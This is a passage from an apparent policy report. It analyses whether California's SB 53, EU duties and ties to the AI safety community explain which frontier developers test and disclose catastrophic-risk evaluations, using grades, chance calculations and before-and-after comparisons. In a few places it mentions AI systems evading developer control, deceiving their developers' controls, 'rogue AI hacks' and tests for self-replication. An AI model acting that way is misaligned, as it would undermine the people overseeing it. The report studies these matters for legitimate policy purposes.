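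Politics may also have played a part. Just Security mentions speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. If suspensions depend on a company's relations with the government, more testing will do little to prevent them.

Developers that think officials will accept good evidence are the most likely to respond. They would probably spend the money on cyber tests and on attempts to break their own safeguards, because those were the subjects of the June dispute. They would have little new reason to test for manipulation or automated AI research. They might also become more careful about which outsiders they give access to, since testers at other companies reportedly found the flaw that led to the directive.

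Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Such a process would probably encourage testing more than a private letter does, because a developer would know what evidence could keep its model on the market.

This pressure falls mainly on American developers with closed models. The government can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and it has much less control over models that Mistral or DeepSeek releases from abroad. The directive also came nine days after the evidence in the record ends, so it can't explain any of the recorded tests unless a developer expected it.

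### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It may still affect testing, because companies have a reason to run tests if an auditor asks to see the results. Any such effect would come too late to have changed how the models in the record were tested.

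The table sets out the federal measures.

| Measure | Binding? | Who it applies to | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty of October 2023 | Yes, until January 2025 | Developers above 10^26 operations | Biological weapons, cyberattack, self-replication and others |
| Agreements with CAISI | No | Companies that sign | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical |
| Order of June 2026 | No | Developers that take part | Cyber |
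| Fable 5 directive | Yes, 12–30 June 2026 | Anthropic | Apparently cyber |
| White House accord | No | The six signatories | Safety controls in general |

### What California's SB 53 covers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year.

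SB 53 can apply to a developer wherever it is based. The statute is not expressly limited to companies based in California, and in *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*, Crowell & Moring expects the state to try to enforce it against any company that sells its AI products there.

The statute defines catastrophic risk by both the size of the harm and its cause. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage to property. The model would have to contribute materially to the harm in one of three ways:

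- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers less than the five risk areas in the record. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful oversight, so helping a human hacker seems to fall outside the definition, although developers often test for it. The definition doesn't mention manipulation or automated AI research. It also excludes information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. This exclusion matters in biology, where a developer may argue that its model only repeats published literature.

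### How a developer's own promises become binding

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. Several of them concern testing, including:

- how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and checks whether a model has reached them;
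- how it uses the results when deciding whether to release a model or use it widely inside the company;
- how it uses outside parties to assess risks and safeguards.

SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they assess, reduce and manage catastrophic risks. It doesn't specify the thresholds, name a benchmark or require outside testers to take part. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for California's lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the approach as "very light-touch" and says the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures.

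A developer probably couldn't comply by writing that it does nothing, because the statute defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. But an assessment doesn't have to be a test. Suppose one developer promises to run biological tests on a helpful-only version of every new model, and another promises to compare each new model's general benchmark scores with those of models already on the market. The first breaks the law if it skips its biological tests, while the second can comply without running any.

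A large frontier developer publishes its summary of risk assessments in a transparency report, which is due whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. If it used no outside evaluators, it apparently only has to say so. An ordinary model card can serve as the report if it contains the required information. The developer can remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

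Developers must also assess risks from models they use internally. A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, though earlier versions of the bill would have made them public. California could therefore know about tests of internally used models that don't appear in the public record.

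Developers can also change their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. California can't reject the change, so a developer that finds a test too expensive can drop it for future models if it explains this publicly.

Before SB 53, a developer that quietly skipped a promised test risked mainly embarrassment. Now that such promises are binding, it also risks a lawsuit, which gives it more reason to run the test. But a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise less or to use vaguer wording, so the net effect on testing depends on which response is stronger. For the largest developers, the pressure to keep existing promises may well matter more, because they had already published detailed policies and would have to justify weakening them.

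### Penalties and enforcement

Under California's SB 53, the penalty for each violation depends on how serious it is, up to a maximum of one million dollars. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at ten million dollars. For a company with annual revenue of 20 billion dollars, one million is 0.005% of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine is 3%. SB 53 also does not let California block a release.

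Several violations could add up to a larger penalty, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity. The statute also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. It protects employees who work on these risks if they report violations or serious dangers to the authorities. Such an employee who knew that a published test had never taken place would therefore be protected in reporting it.

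A dispute in February 2026 shows that a developer's exposure under SB 53 can depend on the wording of its own framework. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with "High" cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Neither side could point to a standard in the statute itself, so a court would have had to interpret OpenAI's framework.

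SB 53 also leaves out some serious incidents. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack, which hit Hugging Face that summer. The law's definitions help explain why. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception aimed at the developer's controls counts even without injury, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it.

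From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must publish annual reports on safety incidents and on employees' disclosures. The reports will be anonymized and aggregated, so they may show how often problems occur but won't help much in judging whether the law changed a particular developer's conduct.

### Which of the nine developers SB 53 covers

The statute doesn't require California to publish a list of the developers it covers, so outsiders have to estimate which ones are covered. The revenue test is easy to apply to the large companies. The computing threshold is harder to apply, because it is ten times the EU's and developers rarely publish their computing totals.

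| Developer | More than 10^26 operations? | Revenue above $500 million? | Large frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Almost certainly | Yes | Practically certain |
| OpenAI | Almost certainly | Yes | Practically certain |
| Google DeepMind | Very likely | Yes, through Alphabet | Very likely |
| xAI | Very likely | Yes, with affiliates | Very likely |
| Meta | Likely | Yes | Likely |
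| Alibaba | Unlikely | Yes | Probably not |
| DeepSeek | Unlikely | Unknown | Probably not |
| Z.ai | Very unlikely | Probably not | Almost certainly not |
| Mistral | Very unlikely | Unknown | Almost certainly not |

The best evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI are exposed to United States law is their own conduct. Anthropic published a framework specifically to comply with SB 53. OpenAI told the Midas Project that it had complied, rather than that the law didn't apply to it. Google's entry is an inference from how closely its models compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

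xAI's computing total is probably well above the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The revenue test is less obvious for a young company, but affiliates count, and xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025. xAI also calls its safety policy a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", which is almost the statute's own term. But Grok 4.1 came out in November 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so xAI didn't have to publish a transparency report when it released the model.

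Among the American companies, Meta's exposure is the most doubtful. Meta reports that training its largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than two-fifths of the 10^26 threshold. Meta has invested heavily in computing since then and has probably trained a model above the threshold or started to. But Muse Spark could be below it. In that case, SB 53 would require Meta to have a framework for its larger models but not to publish a transparency report for Muse Spark, and the 50-page report it published would go beyond what the law required.

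The other four developers are far from the threshold on the estimates used for EU law:

- DeepSeek would have to use about 30 times as much compute as it did for V3.
- Z.ai would have to use about 15 times its estimated total for GLM-5. It also reported revenue of only about 312 million yuan for 2024, or less than 50 million dollars.
- Alibaba would need a model with about 460 billion active parameters if it trained on 36 trillion tokens, as it did for Qwen3.
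- Mistral would have to train Large 4 on about 340 trillion tokens, ten times what would bring it under the EU's presumption of systemic risk.

These estimates leave out later training, and a secret project could mean that SB 53 did require Alibaba or DeepSeek to assess catastrophic risk. Based on the models in the record, though, the law almost certainly required none of the four developers to do so.

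The five developers that SB 53 probably covers are also the five that disclosed tests. This doesn't show that SB 53 caused the testing, because its thresholds select companies with money and powerful models, which make testing more likely anyway. The Legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published frameworks, though not all reported enough. The comparison of conduct around each legal date addresses whether disclosed testing rose when the law took effect.

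The set of companies the law covers could change. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, lists the choice of companies among the main decisions California faces as it implements the law. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, considering whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can check. Only the Legislature can change the thresholds, because lawmakers removed an earlier provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer.

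### New York and Illinois

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer that already complies with California's SB 53 will therefore have done much of the work needed to comply with the other two.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The maximum penalty is one million dollars for a first violation and three million for later ones. Like California's law, it centres on the developer's own framework. Every model in the record was released before the Act takes effect, so it could have affected their testing only if developers acted in anticipation of it.

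Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, whereas California's lawmakers dropped a plan for audits starting in 2030. An auditor could find out whether a developer ran the tests in its framework, used suitable methods and reported the bad results along with the good ones. A developer that expects an audit has a reason to keep better records now. But if auditors only check whether a developer follows its own framework, one with a weak framework could pass easily.

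### Attempts to override state law

The federal government could still remove these duties. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order on national AI policy. Lathrop GPM (2026), a law firm, describes the order as dealing with federal preemption of state AI laws, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. A president can't repeal a state statute by executive order, so the administration would need Congress to pass a law or a court to strike the state law down.

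In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state regulation of AI from a budget bill. Since then, proposals for federal rules have become more serious. Hashim and colleagues counted three major bills that would create federal evaluations of advanced models, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the main elements of the state laws are inspiring a possible federal bill. In November 2026, Ziosi still treated federal policy as unsettled.

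The effect on testing depends on how Congress overrides the state laws. If it replaced them with mandatory evaluations, large developers would for the first time have a direct federal duty to test. If it only blocked them, developers could drop tests from their frameworks without having to explain the change to California.

Even without a new act of Congress, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A developer that does secret work for the government could therefore be exempt from part of the law, and outsiders might not know which part.

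## Comparing developers under different laws

Of the nine developers compared, the five that California's SB 53 probably covers are the same five that disclosed frontier risk tests. They are also the only American companies in the group, so the match could have little to do with the law.

### Turning the grades into points

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gives each developer a letter grade for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing and similar practices. It uses the American grade-point scale, on which a C+ is worth 2.3 points, a D+ 1.3, a D- 0.7 and an F 0. The averages and counts below are this report's own calculations from those points.

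The table shows each developer's points alongside its ties to the AI safety community and its legal position. "Yes" includes cases where coverage is only likely, and "no" includes cases where it is probably absent.

| Developer | Grade | Points | Ties | Signed EU safety chapter | EU duty to test | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.3 | Close | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.3 | Close | Yes | Yes | Yes |
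| Google DeepMind | C+ | 2.3 | Close | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.3 | Weak | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | D- | 0.7 | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba | F | 0 | Weak | No | Doubtful | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0 | Weak | No | Doubtful | No |
| Z.ai | F | 0 | Weak | No | No | No |
| Mistral | F | 0 | Weak | Yes | No | No |

The points are less precise than they look, because the Institute averages its reviewers' grades and then reports the result as a letter, which hides small differences. For example, it describes OpenAI as the leader in risk assessment, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a C+.

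An F can also stand for an average slightly above zero. Mistral received five Fs and one D- across the index's six domains. If every F counted as zero, its overall score would be about 0.12, but the published score is 0.33. The true gaps between developers may therefore be smaller than the ones calculated here, though their order would stay the same.

A more awkward problem is that the grades may partly measure legal compliance. The Future of Life Institute gave reviewers summaries of the EU's Code of Practice, SB 53 and other rules alongside the evidence on each company. It told them to treat the summaries as background and not as a marking scheme, but a reviewer might still have marked a company down for leaving out something that the law requires.

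### Developers that signed the EU safety chapter

The five developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice average

(2.3 + 2.3 + 2.3 + 0.7 + 0) ÷ 5 = 1.52,

while the four that did not sign average 0.33. Signing seems to go with much better testing.

But three of the five signers also have close ties to the safety community. Among the six developers with weak ties, the two signers (xAI and Mistral) average 0.35 and the four non-signers (Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai) average 0.33. Nearly all of the gap between signers and non-signers therefore came from the three developers with close ties.

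This is what one would expect if a signature mainly shows willingness. But the result depends heavily on two grades. If xAI had received the same D+ as Meta, the weak-tie signers would average 0.65, twice the non-signers' average. A D+ is plausible for a newer xAI model. In its July 2026 card for Grok 4.5, xAI describes the model's knowledge of dual-use biology and chemistry as "solid but sub-threshold", whereas it gave Grok 4.1 no rating. The grades are therefore no good evidence that signing leads to testing, but they also can't show that it makes no difference.

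### Developers that SB 53 covers

Dividing the developers by SB 53 coverage separates them much more clearly. If the law covers all five American developers, they average 1.78 and the other four average zero. The gap remains among developers with weak ties to the safety community, where Meta and xAI average 1.0 and the other four average zero.

This comparison does not show that SB 53 works. xAI's card for Grok 4.1, from November 2025, predates the law, so SB 53 can't have required it. xAI may have been preparing for the law, but the grades don't show whether it was. Without xAI, the comparison among weak-tie developers rests on Meta alone.

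The larger difficulty is that coverage coincides with other things that could lead a company to test:

- **Country.** Replace the heading "SB 53" in the table with "American" and every entry in the column stays the same. American developers compete for the same customers and staff, so they could have copied one another's safety reports without any legal pressure.
- **Compute.** The same five are the only ones likely to have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so they probably also have the most capable models and the most reason to test them.
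- **Money.** The overlap is looser here, because Alibaba also has revenue far above California's threshold of 500 million dollars. It still received an F, so money alone does not explain the testing.

Alibaba is quite informative because it could afford outside experts and months of testing as easily as xAI could, yet it disclosed nothing. But the two companies differ in country, legal coverage and probably compute, so we can't tell from Alibaba's F which of the three mattered.

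### Developers with a duty to test under EU law

SB 53 mainly requires developers to describe their assessments, while the EU's AI Act requires them to run tests. The EU law should therefore, in principle, better explain which developers test. Whether it does depends on DeepSeek and Alibaba, and it is unclear whether their compute exceeds the EU's threshold.

If neither model has systemic risk, the EU duty applies to the same five developers as SB 53, and the averages are the same, 1.78 and zero. The grades then can't even distinguish the effect of European law from that of Californian law.

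If both models do have systemic risk, seven developers have the duty and average 1.27, while Z.ai and Mistral average zero. Among weak-tie developers, the four with the duty average 0.5 and the two without it average zero. The gap still favours the legal explanation, but DeepSeek and Alibaba would have had a legal duty to test and disclosed nothing.

That would be evidence that a legal duty alone is not enough to make developers carry out and disclose testing. It would not show that the duty had no effect, because the Commission could not yet impose fines at the time and developers can keep most results private. So the European comparison depends more on the two estimates of training compute than on the grades.

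### How often chance would do as well

With only nine developers, it is possible to list every way the labels could have fallen. The number of ways to choose three developers out of nine is

(9 × 8 × 7) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 84.

There are 84 ways to assign the label "close ties" at random to three of the nine developers, and only one of them gives it to the top three. There are 126 ways to choose five of the nine, and only one of them picks the top five. For each comparison, the table shows how many of the possible arrangements produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

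| Developers compared with the rest | All nine | Arrangements that do as well | Weak-tie six | Arrangements that do as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close ties | 2.30 v 0.33 | 1 in 84 | – | – |
| Signed EU safety chapter | 1.52 v 0.33 | 9 in 126 | 0.35 v 0.33 | 9 in 15 |
| Covered by SB 53 | 1.78 v 0 | 1 in 126 | 1.00 v 0 | 1 in 15 |
| EU duty, doubtful cases out | 1.78 v 0 | 1 in 126 | 1.00 v 0 | 1 in 15 |
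| EU duty, doubtful cases in | 1.27 v 0 | 6 in 36 | 0.50 v 0 | 6 in 15 |

Law and ties both fit as well as they could, because each group of developers fills the top places. The figure for law, 1 in 126, is smaller than the 1 in 84 for ties only because there are more ways to choose five developers than three.

The counts also don't show what causes the pattern. Luck is an unlikely explanation, but less unlikely than the calculated odds, because someone who tries enough ways of dividing nine companies will eventually find one that fits. Any label that picks out the same five companies, such as "American", has the same odds of 1 in 126.

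### Why the table can't choose between law and ties

The developers fall into three groups. Those covered by law and with close ties to the AI safety community average 2.3, those covered but with weak ties average 1.0, and those not covered and with weak ties average zero.

Meta and xAI do worse than Anthropic, which they should match if law were the whole explanation, and better than Mistral, which they should match if ties were. Ties may make a developer test more thoroughly, while something else gets it to test at all. That could be law, but the grades fit equally well if it is being American or having a very capable model.

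How much ties seem to explain also depends on the measure of testing. The three developers with close ties disclosed tests in an average of 4.7 out of five risk areas, Meta and xAI in four each, and the rest in none. By this count, ties add very little. They matter much more in the grades reviewers gave for the quality of the work. The grades are probably the better guide, even though the Institute is itself part of the safety community, because the count treats xAI's thin tests as equal to Google DeepMind's.

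The sample has no developer with close ties to the AI safety community that SB 53 doesn't cover. Thorough testing by such a developer would suggest that ties are sufficient without that law. If it did not test, that would suggest that ties are insufficient without law or something that accompanies it. The nine developers in the sample can't show which it would do.

### Why a regression would not help

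A regression estimates how much each factor adds to the outcome when the others stay the same. Run on these nine developers, it gives

points = 1.0 × (covered by SB 53) + 1.3 × (close ties),

where each bracket is 1 if the description is true and 0 if it is false. The equation accounts for 98% of the variation in the points, which looks like an excellent result.

These estimates only restate the three group averages. The 1.0 is the average for Meta and xAI, and the 1.3 is the difference between that average and 2.3. The estimated effect of coverage is not much use, because it falls to 0.7 without Meta and rises to 1.3 without xAI.

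The two explanations also overlap. Ties alone account for about 84% of the variation and coverage alone for about 76%. These add up to 160% because much of the variation fits either explanation, and a regression can't determine how much of that shared part is due to each. It can't separate coverage from country at all, because the "American" and "covered by SB 53" columns are identical. The software would either drop one of them or report an error.

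A larger sample would help only if it included different combinations of law, country and compute. Suppose a tenth developer were American, covered and had done some testing. Six covered developers would then fill the top six places out of ten, which happens by chance in 1 of 210 arrangements. Chance would be a less plausible explanation, but the three factors would be as hard to separate as before.

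### Coding Meta and xAI differently

Because the comparison relies so much on Meta and xAI, it is worth checking what happens if someone classifies them differently.

An observer who mistakenly counted Meta's contracts with outside testers as ties could put Meta in the group with close ties.

Whether xAI counts as covered depends on whether one classifies the company or the model. The company almost certainly considers itself covered, since it states in the framework it updated on 30 December 2025 that the document complies with California's act. But the graded model, Grok 4.1, came out before the act took effect, so one could reasonably classify it as uncovered. Muse Spark's coverage is also uncertain, because Meta may have trained it with fewer than 10^26 operations.

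| Change in coding | Close ties v rest | SB 53 v rest | SB 53 v rest, weak ties only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 v 0.33 | 1.78 v 0 | 1.00 v 0 |
| Meta has close ties | 2.05 v 0.14 | 1.78 v 0 | 0.70 v 0 |
| Grok 4.1 is uncovered | 2.30 v 0.33 | 2.05 v 0.14 | 1.30 v 0.14 |
| Both of the above | 2.05 v 0.14 | 2.05 v 0.14 | No covered developer left |
| Muse Spark is uncovered | 2.30 v 0.33 | 1.90 v 0.26 | 0.70 v 0.26 |

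Every version of the comparison shows large gaps in grades between developers with and without close ties, and between those covered and not covered by SB 53. Whether the two factors can be separated, however, depends on how developers are classified. If Meta is moved to the close-tie group and Grok 4.1 is counted as uncovered, the four developers with close ties are the same four covered by SB 53, and no calculation from the grades could distinguish the effect of ties from that of the law.

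Moving Meta also changes the result for the EU safety chapter. The weak-tie signers still average 0.35, but the non-signers' average falls to zero, so the gap between them, which had almost vanished, is now 0.35.

If either Grok 4.1 or Muse Spark fell outside SB 53, a developer with weak ties to the AI safety community tested a model without a duty under SB 53 to report on it. That would refute the claim that such developers test only when SB 53 requires it, but not the broader claim that they test only when some law requires it, because the EU duty very likely applied to both models once they were available in Europe.

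### Which developer would break the deadlock

A developer that one explanation can't account for would be more informative than any recalculation, even if it barely changed the averages. Among developers with weak ties to the safety community, one that is covered by the law but doesn't test would show that coverage is not enough, and one that tests without being covered would show that coverage is not necessary.

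xAI briefly looked like a covered developer that did not test. Forkast, a trade publication, reported that the company, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, had released Grok 4.5 with no model card and no safety benchmarks. Fortune had made a similar complaint about Grok 4 a year earlier. But xAI has since published a card for Grok 4.5, dated 14 July 2026, with five evaluations on biology and chemistry and two on cyber. A card that comes after the release might still breach SB 53, but an observer looking for a developer that does not test should wait at least a few weeks before recording an empty row.

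DeepSeek and Alibaba remain the best candidates among the nine. If the Commission confirmed that V4 or Qwen 3.5 Max has systemic risk, that model's empty row would become evidence about a developer legally required to test.

### Candidates beyond the nine

METR's December 2025 list of companies with published safety policies could supply more cases. It includes seven that the index did not grade: Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Magic, Cohere, Naver and G42. A policy describes what a company intends to do, so each company would need a row listing its disclosed tests before it could be added to the comparison.

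Amazon has the strongest evidence of actual testing. Its framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commits the company to safeguards for any model that crosses them. Amazon has published evaluations of two models, Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite, covering weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. For Nova 2.0 Lite, it combined benchmarks with expert red-teaming and studies of how much the model helps people. None of the nine developers in the index reported a human uplift trial for its graded model, so Amazon may have gone further than any of them on this point.

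Amazon released Nova Premier in April 2025, before the EU duty or SB 53 applied, so it seems to have tested with neither law in force, although it may have expected both. Its ties to the safety community are harder to classify. It is a major investor in Anthropic, which could count as a tie, and its framework refers to the voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. Because Amazon is also American and very rich, its case can't separate the effect of law from the effects of country or money. The case still weakens the claim that large American companies test only because a law already binds them.

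Microsoft and NVIDIA would be useful comparisons if neither has trained a model above California's threshold, because the law would not cover them even though they are based in the same country as the covered developers and also have large revenues. According to METR, Microsoft's policy has capability thresholds and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in tests, while NVIDIA's has neither. If both companies tested equally well, that would suggest the details of a policy matter less than the company's resources. Microsoft's large stake in OpenAI raises the same question about ties as Amazon's stake in Anthropic.

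Magic, a small American developer of coding models, probably earns too little for SB 53's fullest duties to apply. It promised to develop detailed tests for cyberattack, AI research, self-replication and biological weapons before deploying frontier coding models. If it has released such a model with those tests, it would be an American company that tested without the revenue or full legal duties of the others. If it has not released one, it can't be included in the comparison.

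The three companies from outside the United States could do more to break the link between country and testing:

- **Cohere**, from Canada, is the least promising. Its policy deals mainly with malware, child sexual exploitation, unlawful discrimination and insecure code. It could follow that policy perfectly and still leave most of a frontier risk record empty.
- **Naver**, from South Korea, covers loss of control and misuse such as biochemical weapons. Its policy says when it will evaluate models, but METR does not count it among those with capability thresholds.
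- **G42**, from the United Arab Emirates, tracks biological threats and cyberattack. Its policy includes thresholds and a commitment to draw out a model's full ability.

G42 looks like the best candidate for a developer that tests for catastrophic risks although no law requires it to. If it has published serious results for a model below both the Californian and the European thresholds, neither those laws nor an American head office could explain the testing. An observer would still have to check the rules in G42's home country and whether people from the safety community helped write its policy. If they did, the testing might be another effect of ties to that community.

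Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also published frontier risk tests, is a weaker candidate for this comparison. It mostly tested other developers' models, so it did not have to choose, as a company does, between testing its own product and releasing it sooner.

METR's list is much less useful for finding covered developers that do not test, because every company on it has promised to do something about severe risks. Large developers without a policy are a better place to look. ByteDance and Moonshot, two Chinese companies outside the index, could each have a model above the EU's threshold. If either does, and offers it in Europe without disclosing any tests, it would be a covered developer with weak ties to the safety community and no disclosed testing, which none of the nine certainly is.

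## Checking what changed at each legal date

The five developers that SB 53 probably covers are also the only American ones in the sample, so comparing developers with one another can't separate the law from the country. Comparing each developer with its own past gets round this, because Meta was as American before SB 53 took effect as it was afterwards. If law drives testing, developers should test more when a rule is announced or takes effect, and less when a government repeals it. The change should also be largest at the developers that the rule newly binds. As a formula,

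effect of law ≈ (change at newly bound developers) − (change at other developers).

The subtraction removes anything that affects everyone, such as better test methods. It works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. That is doubtful here, because most of the developers outside SB 53 are Chinese and have less capable models.

### Allowing for anticipation

Developers usually know about a rule long before it binds them.

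| Event | When developers could expect it | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| End of the US reporting duty | November 2024, when Trump won the election after promising repeal | 20 January 2025 |
| EU duty to test | 2024, when the EU adopted the AI Act | 2 August 2025 |
| SB 53 | 29 September 2025, when California's governor signed it | 1 January 2026 |
| EU fines and inspections | 2024 | 2 August 2026 |

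Suppose a developer tests in two risk areas, adds a third when a law is signed, and adds a fourth when the law takes effect. Comparing models from just before and after the date it takes effect would show only one new area, although the law caused two. Using a "before" model released before the signing, and leaving out models released between the two dates, avoids this undercount. For SB 53, this means leaving out Grok 4.1, which xAI released seven weeks after the governor signed the bill.

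A longer gap, however, gives other causes more time to affect testing. It also works badly for the EU, where developers could read the Act a year before the duties began, but the European Commission published the detailed Code only on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before they began.

Release dates also lag behind testing. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the EU duties began, which is too little time to design and run a large set of biological tests. GPT-5 therefore belongs with the models that developers tested before the duties began.

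### Testing before any duty existed

OpenAI published results from its safety tests of GPT-4 in a system card in March 2023, seven months before the United States first required any developer to report such tests. More than 50 outside experts had probed the model in areas including cybersecurity and weapons. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The center found the model ineffective at this but had no access to the final version.

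Anthropic reported in July 2023 that it had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts studying what its models could reveal about biological weapons. In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which tested Gemini 1.0 for persuasion, cyberattack, self-replication and reasoning about itself. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but some early warning signs.

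These three developers have close ties to the safety community, but Meta, which has few, did something similar. Its July 2023 paper on Llama 2 mentions tests of whether the models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The paper gives no scores and describes almost none of the method, so it is much weaker evidence than the GPT-4 card. Still, it makes it hard to argue that developers with weak ties test for catastrophic risk only when a law requires it.

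Governments influenced developers in this period without legislating. In July 2023, seven American companies, including Meta, promised the White House that they would test for biological and cyber risks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the institute's own evaluations of frontier systems to November 2023. According to METR, companies began publishing safety policies in September 2023, and sixteen promised in Seoul in May 2024 to write one. Four more joined later. Some of this may have been an attempt to make legislation unnecessary. That would in a sense be an effect of law, but comparing what developers did before and after a legal date could not detect it.

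### After the US reporting duty ended

The January 2025 repeal of the reporting duty allows the same check in reverse. If the duty had kept developers testing, they should have cut back once it ended.

OpenAI and Anthropic kept testing for biological risks after the repeal. In September 2024, while the duty was still in force, OpenAI found that o1-preview could help experts plan the production of known biological threats. In February 2025, a month after the repeal, it reported that its deep research system was close to giving novices meaningful help, as METR recounts. Anthropic tested how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, helped novices and whether it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. Some of these tests probably took place before the repeal. But in May 2025 Anthropic reported another round of biological tests for Claude Opus 4 and tightened its safeguards as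 a result.

Publication did become patchier that spring. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish a model card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. For Llama 3.1, Meta had described experiments on how much the model helped people plan cyber, chemical and biological attacks. For Llama 4, released in April 2025, the Future of Life Institute found a claim that Meta had run chemical and biological tests, but no account of their scope or method.

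Competition seems a likelier cause of this than the repeal, because the old duty required developers to report results to the government but not to publish them. The repeal explains Meta's case especially poorly, since Llama 3.1, the model for which Meta published its fuller account, was well below the duty's computing threshold and so was probably never covered. The government had also stopped asking for results, which may have contributed.

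The number of published safety policies grew after the repeal. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 published theirs in February 2025, and xAI published a draft. The companies had promised in Seoul to publish them before that month's summit in Paris, so in this case a voluntary deadline seems to have mattered more than the loss of a legal duty.

The repeal is fairly good evidence that the reporting duty was not what kept OpenAI and Anthropic testing in 2025. It is weaker evidence about whether the duty had led them to test more in the first place. Continuing to test costs much less than starting, so a company that hired experts and built tests because of a law may keep testing after the law is repealed.

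### The EU Code and duties of 2025

The Code could have changed little at the leading developers if it mostly described what they already did. Before the Code was final, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft, measure by measure, with the safety policies, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies. For most of the measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies.

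Their study shows that the measures had precedents, not that companies complied with them. It counts a passage if it is relevant to the measure, even if the company promises less than the measure requires or hasn't kept the promise. Finding precedents at five companies out of a dozen also leaves many that had nothing comparable. So the Code could change little about what the best developers did, but it could change the others much more, or make the best ones more consistent. The Future of Life Institute found such inconsistency in evidence gathered up to 8 November 2025, three months after the duties began, and concluded that company practice still fell short of the rigour described in the Code.

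Model documents from before and after August 2025 give a similar impression. Google DeepMind used the same five machine-learning research tasks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released before the EU duties began, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released after. It also added a harder set of cyber challenges that simulate complete attacks. OpenAI's cyber testing on simulated networks grew from five scenarios for GPT-5 to 15 for GPT-5.5. Developers would have needed harder tests even without the EU duties, because old tests become too easy for more capable models.

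Changes in which risks developers test for are more informative, because the Code specifies some risks that developers had neglected:

- **Chemical weapons.** Anthropic disclosed no tests of chemical risk for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. For Claude Opus 4.7, in 2026, it used two chemistry experts. This is the change the Code would predict, though it is a small one, and SB 53 also covers chemical weapons.
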